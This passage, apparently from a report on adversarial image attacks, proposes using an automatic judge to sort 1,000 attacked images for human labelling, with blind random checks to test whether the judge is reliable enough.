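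For now, the safest use of an automatic judge is to decide where human labels are most needed. It could sort all 1,000 attacked images into three groups: likely unchanged, likely relabelled and uncertain. People would then label all the uncertain images and a random sample of the other two groups, without seeing how the judge sorted them. If they relabel many of the images in the "likely unchanged" sample, the judge isn't good enough for this attack, and people have to label the remaining images too.
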